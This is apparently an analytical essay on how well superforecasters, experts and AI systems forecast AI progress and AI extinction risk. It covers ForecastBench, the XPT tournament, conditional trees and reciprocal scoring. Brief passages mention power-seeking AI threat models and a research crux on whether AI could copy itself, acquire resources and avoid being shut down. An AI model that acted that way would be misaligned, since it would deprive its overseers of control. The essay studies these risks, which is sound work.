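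The first checkable forecasts were mostly too low. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared them with events up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI could do software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, but AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

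Todd judges that, overall, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts were somewhat closer. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

Scoring forecasts this early makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they did. If someone predicts a level for the end of 2026, a result in April can show that the number was too low, but no result can show that it was too high until the year ends. The misses on FrontierMath are too large for early scoring alone to explain, but a fair count of overestimates and underestimates won't be possible until the deadlines pass.

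Some forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts review, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the result was unfavorable to it. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

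AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone forecast, including specialists. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers took part in a survey on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. So outsiders' reliance on base rates can't be the only reason that forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

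Forecasters underestimated what AI could already do in biology. For a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The typical answer was after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that a model available in spring 2025 already matched such a team. Epoch AI sees the same mistake in the AI Digest survey, where many respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with dangerous biology. Careful updating does little to help forecasters who start with an outdated view of what current systems can do, and in AI a view can become outdated in months.

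### Superforecasters as a yardstick for AI

Researchers also use superforecasters to measure how well AI systems forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, gives AI systems 500 questions per round about events that haven't happened yet. It generates half automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It compares the AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

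In a panel survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Unusually, the superforecasters expected the fastest progress. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them thought an early win would mean little. One reason they gave was that the institute tests new systems every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by luck.

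The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress. Extending the trend in a straight line, it projected that AI would draw level in November 2026, give or take a year. In July 2026, about four months before the projected date, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' own forecast of 2028 can't yet be called wrong, because they were asked about AI beating the standard, and the institute says its results fit a tie better than a win.

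The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored too close to the superforecasters to tell apart. This doesn't show that they are equal, because only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have been settled, and a sample that small can miss a real difference.

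Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison a week later. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. The superforecasters barely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. The human results were also two years old. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, who runs the company, adds that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

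Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is already a good forecast. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), checked how well a system could score by copying. On market questions, the institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date, which participants were not shown, from the forecaster's Brier score. A forecast equal to that later price scores zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the price they had been shown. The superforecasters scored −0.0173 and Cassi's system scored −0.0220.

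Copying market prices alone would not have earned Cassi that score, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. But both leads over the market are uncertain. Among 527 entries, one or two would probably do this well by luck, and neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for that. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis.

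A live contest on shared questions avoids most of these problems. Metaculus regularly pits ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer, a margin that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

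Hatch objects that Metaculus's professionals are not certified superforecasters and don't work the way superforecaster teams do, so it remains open whether a practised team would still beat the best AI systems. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the 2024 answers. There is now good evidence that AI roughly matches individual forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reverses his view of a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, though he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

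None of this has yet produced better forecasts of AI itself. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before OpenAI published its solution. Some of the specialists he consulted don't think this shows a flaw in the method, since good forecasters will sometimes be surprised. But a run of surprises in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck than a single large one, even allowing for their common cause.

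### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. The AI questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced system, American spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and software and information services' share of the US economy. Others cover global temperature, clean energy, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

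The sharpest disagreement the Forecasting Research Institute mentions is over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

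## Estimates of AI risk that cannot yet be scored

The best-known forecasts from the XPT are about whether humanity will survive the century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster gave about a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Domain experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other threats, but the gap was especially large for AI.

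Four months of argument hardly changed these views, although the organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, because they had little fear of soon being proved wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years.

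The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 settled short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was a weak test, because few of the questions were about AI, and a person can be good at forecasting the price of hydrogen without knowing whether a superhuman AI would be dangerous.

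### How many outcomes it would take

Suppose there were many separate dangers of this kind, and one forecaster gave each a 3% chance while another gave each 0.38%. Each catastrophe that happened would favour the first forecaster by 3 to 0.38, or about 7.9 to 1, and each that did not happen would favour the second by 99.62 to 97, or about 1.027 to 1. One combines the ratios from independent questions by multiplying them or, equivalently, adding their logarithms.

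If 3% is correct, the first forecaster's average gain per question is

0.03 × ln(7.9) − 0.97 × ln(1.027) ≈ 0.036

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20) ≈ 3.0, so it would take about 80 settled questions to favour the first forecaster that strongly. If 0.38% is correct, the second forecaster's average gain is

0.9962 × ln(1.027) − 0.0038 × ln(7.9) ≈ 0.019

and it would take about 160.

Extinction provides only one question on which to score forecasters. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.027 to 1, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The XPT's forecasts for 2030 will hardly help. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then, and domain experts gave 0.35%. If that doesn't happen, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

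The Brier score also gives people little reason to be careful with such small probabilities. Someone who believes the probability is 3% but reports 0.38% should expect a score only (0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0007 worse than if they had reported 3%.

### A debate between sceptics and worried experts

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that participants had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI, which was one topic among several. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller debate about AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

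The researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

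The medians changed little, from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so the size of the gap between the groups does not indicate what experts or superforecasters think in general. But the gap barely shrank, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Lack of time or simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the XPT result.

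Despite their different headline estimates, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far better than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond to the danger. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

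The sceptics gave a 30% chance of disaster over the next thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%, counting outcomes short of extinction such as the loss of half the population. So a good part of the dispute is about timing. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues found that these differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor way to forecast.

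Such arguments can give very different answers depending on how someone divides them into steps. In a report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, starting with whether people will be able to build sufficiently advanced AI. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which multiply to about 5%. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely, used three steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

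Most of that difference comes from disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe, but the format may also contribute. Eli Lifland objects in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's format pushes readers towards low estimates, because each extra premise is another chance to avoid catastrophe. Someone who instead listed everything that has to go right for humanity to be safe, and multiplied those probabilities, could easily get a low chance of safety.

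The same problem could affect the superforecasters Good Judgment recruited to put probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, as described in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023). Good Judgment also asked them directly about the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a question that doesn't depend on how the argument is divided into premises.

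### Looking for evidence before 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the sceptics and the concerned group to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of AI risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimates if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would lower theirs if it was no. For a typical pair of opponents, though, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

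Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be weak cruxes, meaning that neither side thought such results bore strongly on the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks therefore need not have changed many minds about that risk. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already proposed more systematic ways to use short-term questions. In the simplest, researchers ask informed people to name early signs of a long-run outcome, then keep a cluster of signs that seem closely tied to the outcome but not to each other. In 2015, for example, experts named three early signs of a future in which AI displaces large numbers of white-collar workers by about 2040. Forecasters can be scored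 on each sign as it is settled, and those who do well gain some credibility about the long-run outcome. This method depends on the link between the signs and the outcome, which experts still judge by hunch. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that no one knows how fast such links weaken over time.

A conditional tree shows how a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on earlier events. The forecaster starts with an event that will be settled within a few years, estimates the chance of a later event both if the first one happens and if it doesn't, and continues until reaching the catastrophe. In an invented example by Karger and colleagues, the first event is AI scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, which has a 50% chance. The next is the world economy growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is AI causing an existential catastrophe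 by 2070.

| Programming score by 2030 | Chance of fast growth | Catastrophe, with fast growth | Catastrophe, without it | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| Below 70% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |

The forecaster's estimate today is 7.4%, the average of the two rows, and in 2030 it will move to either 13.4% or 1.4%. If the tree began with an unrelated question, such as whether the Boston Red Sox would win the 2030 World Series, the answer would not change the estimate.

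*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this approach produces better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would shift their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would substantially shift the forecaster's estimate.

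In one case from the debate between sceptics and worried experts, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% gives another event a 20% chance. They would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if that event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised estimates must average 25%, because anyone who expects to end up at a different number should move there now. Asking whether the event will happen is roughly 5% to 10% as useful as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

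Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Across all deadlines, the most informative interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response. It provided 6.3% of the information that certainty would, compared with 0.28% for the most informative popular question.

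That is a large improvement over a low standard, and it depends on eight people's guesses about how their own beliefs would change. When events surprised the experts in Tetlock's first study, they changed their beliefs much less than their stated odds required, and these forecasters may do the same. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether they do once the answers start to become known in 2030.

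### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring evaluates forecasts without using outcomes. Researchers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. Forecasters get their scores within days.

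Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers may not bother to do the work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people who win a prize if they give the same answer about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, or all say zero and win the same prize. But if everyone knows that one of them will do the modelling regardless, the others can only match that person by doing it too.

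A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't also has a reason to leave it out of the forecast. The proposed remedy is to use large teams, so that both are likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when the information is an obscure news article, but much less when it is an argument. In the AI debates, both sides had heard the arguments and still disagreed, so a forecaster who found one convincing would have to ignore it when predicting the forecast of a team that didn't.

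To test the method, the researchers surveyed 1,479 people online in June 2021, asking them to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a raffle unrelated to their forecasts. The researchers excluded 195 people for reasons such as rushing or failing attention checks, which left 1,284. Negative scores in the table mean smaller errors than the raffle group's average.

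| | Median score for central forecasts | Median score for the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Raffle | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Forecasters who predicted the superforecasters' estimates did as well on the main measure as those who predicted events, and slightly worse on the other measure. Both groups did better than the raffle group. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations still look sound in hindsight, though nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt.

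The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2100 would be right. Its superforecasters forecast events a few weeks away reliably, so people who tried to predict their answers were also aiming close to the truth. Nobody knows whose answers about extinction from AI are close to the truth. A person rewarded for predicting the answer of the XPT's superforecasters should say about 0.38%, while one rewarded for predicting the answer of its domain experts should say about 3%.

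### Objections to putting a number on extinction

Some critics think forecasters should not give such probabilities at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases that could provide a base rate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no such record of civilisations that built superhuman AI.

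The debate between the sceptics and the concerned group supports them, because slow historical change and the fate of large mammals are both rough reference classes, and they lead to very different estimates.

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gave the best defense of collecting these estimates in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that people who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is or isn't big enough to matter, but rarely say what probability they have in mind. Writing the numbers down makes the disagreement visible, even if both groups are wrong. This is a good reason to collect the estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AI forecasts more the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare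 for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and his colleagues object to the whole programme on statistical grounds. In some domains, such as pandemics and wars, a few cases cause most of the harm. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, but one would then kill two million and the other 500 million. A forecaster who says 1% for both gets the same score for both, because the score doesn't measure how many people would die, which is most of what matters. Taleb and his colleagues also doubt that skill at ordinary questions carries over to such extremes.

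Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant for this. IARPA chose questions about events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because such questions reveal differences in skill. Tetlock and his colleagues argue that better short-term forecasts can still give early warning of larger dangers, and illustrate this with rough figures. To catch 84% of real threats, a decision-maker would have to accept false alarms in 67% of the cases where there was no threat if relying on ordinary forecasters, and in 50% if relying on superforecasters. They leave policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept.

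They also argue that precaution requires estimating probabilities. If every frightening story justified action, anyone could block a technology by inventing one, and deciding which stories to ignore requires judging how likely they are.

Part of Taleb's criticism is that a single probability leaves out the size of an event, which matters less for extinction because its size is fixed. The doubt about forecasting skill applies in full, and Tetlock and colleagues partly concede it. They accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

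### Who is more likely to be wrong?

The gap between 0.38% and 3% could mean that the domain experts worry too much. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so a panel of specialists will include more of them than their arguments alone would justify. The XPT offers some support for this explanation, because its experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other threats, and the most worried participants overestimated how much others shared their fears.

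The disagreement could equally mean that the superforecasters worry too little. They developed their skills on questions about the next few months, when little usually changes and base rates are a good guide. A technology that can do most human mental work has no precedent, and they have already underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. But different expectations about the speed of progress can't alone explain the disagreement, because even the sceptics in the later debate expected very powerful AI this century.

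Both explanations may be true, in which case the right estimate could lie between the two estimates or outside them. The studies so far can't separate the explanations, because they mostly compared worried experts with sceptical superforecasters. It would help to compare people with similar forecasting records but different backgrounds, and to recruit AI specialists at random instead of through networks of people already concerned about the risk.

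MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, where a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. If those estimates are right, about two or more of the 18 should happen on average. If none does, that will be some evidence that experts on AI risk are too pessimistic, but it won't be conclusive. The estimates assume that governments and companies take no extra precautions, so the experts could say, perhaps correctly, that precautions prevented the catastrophes.
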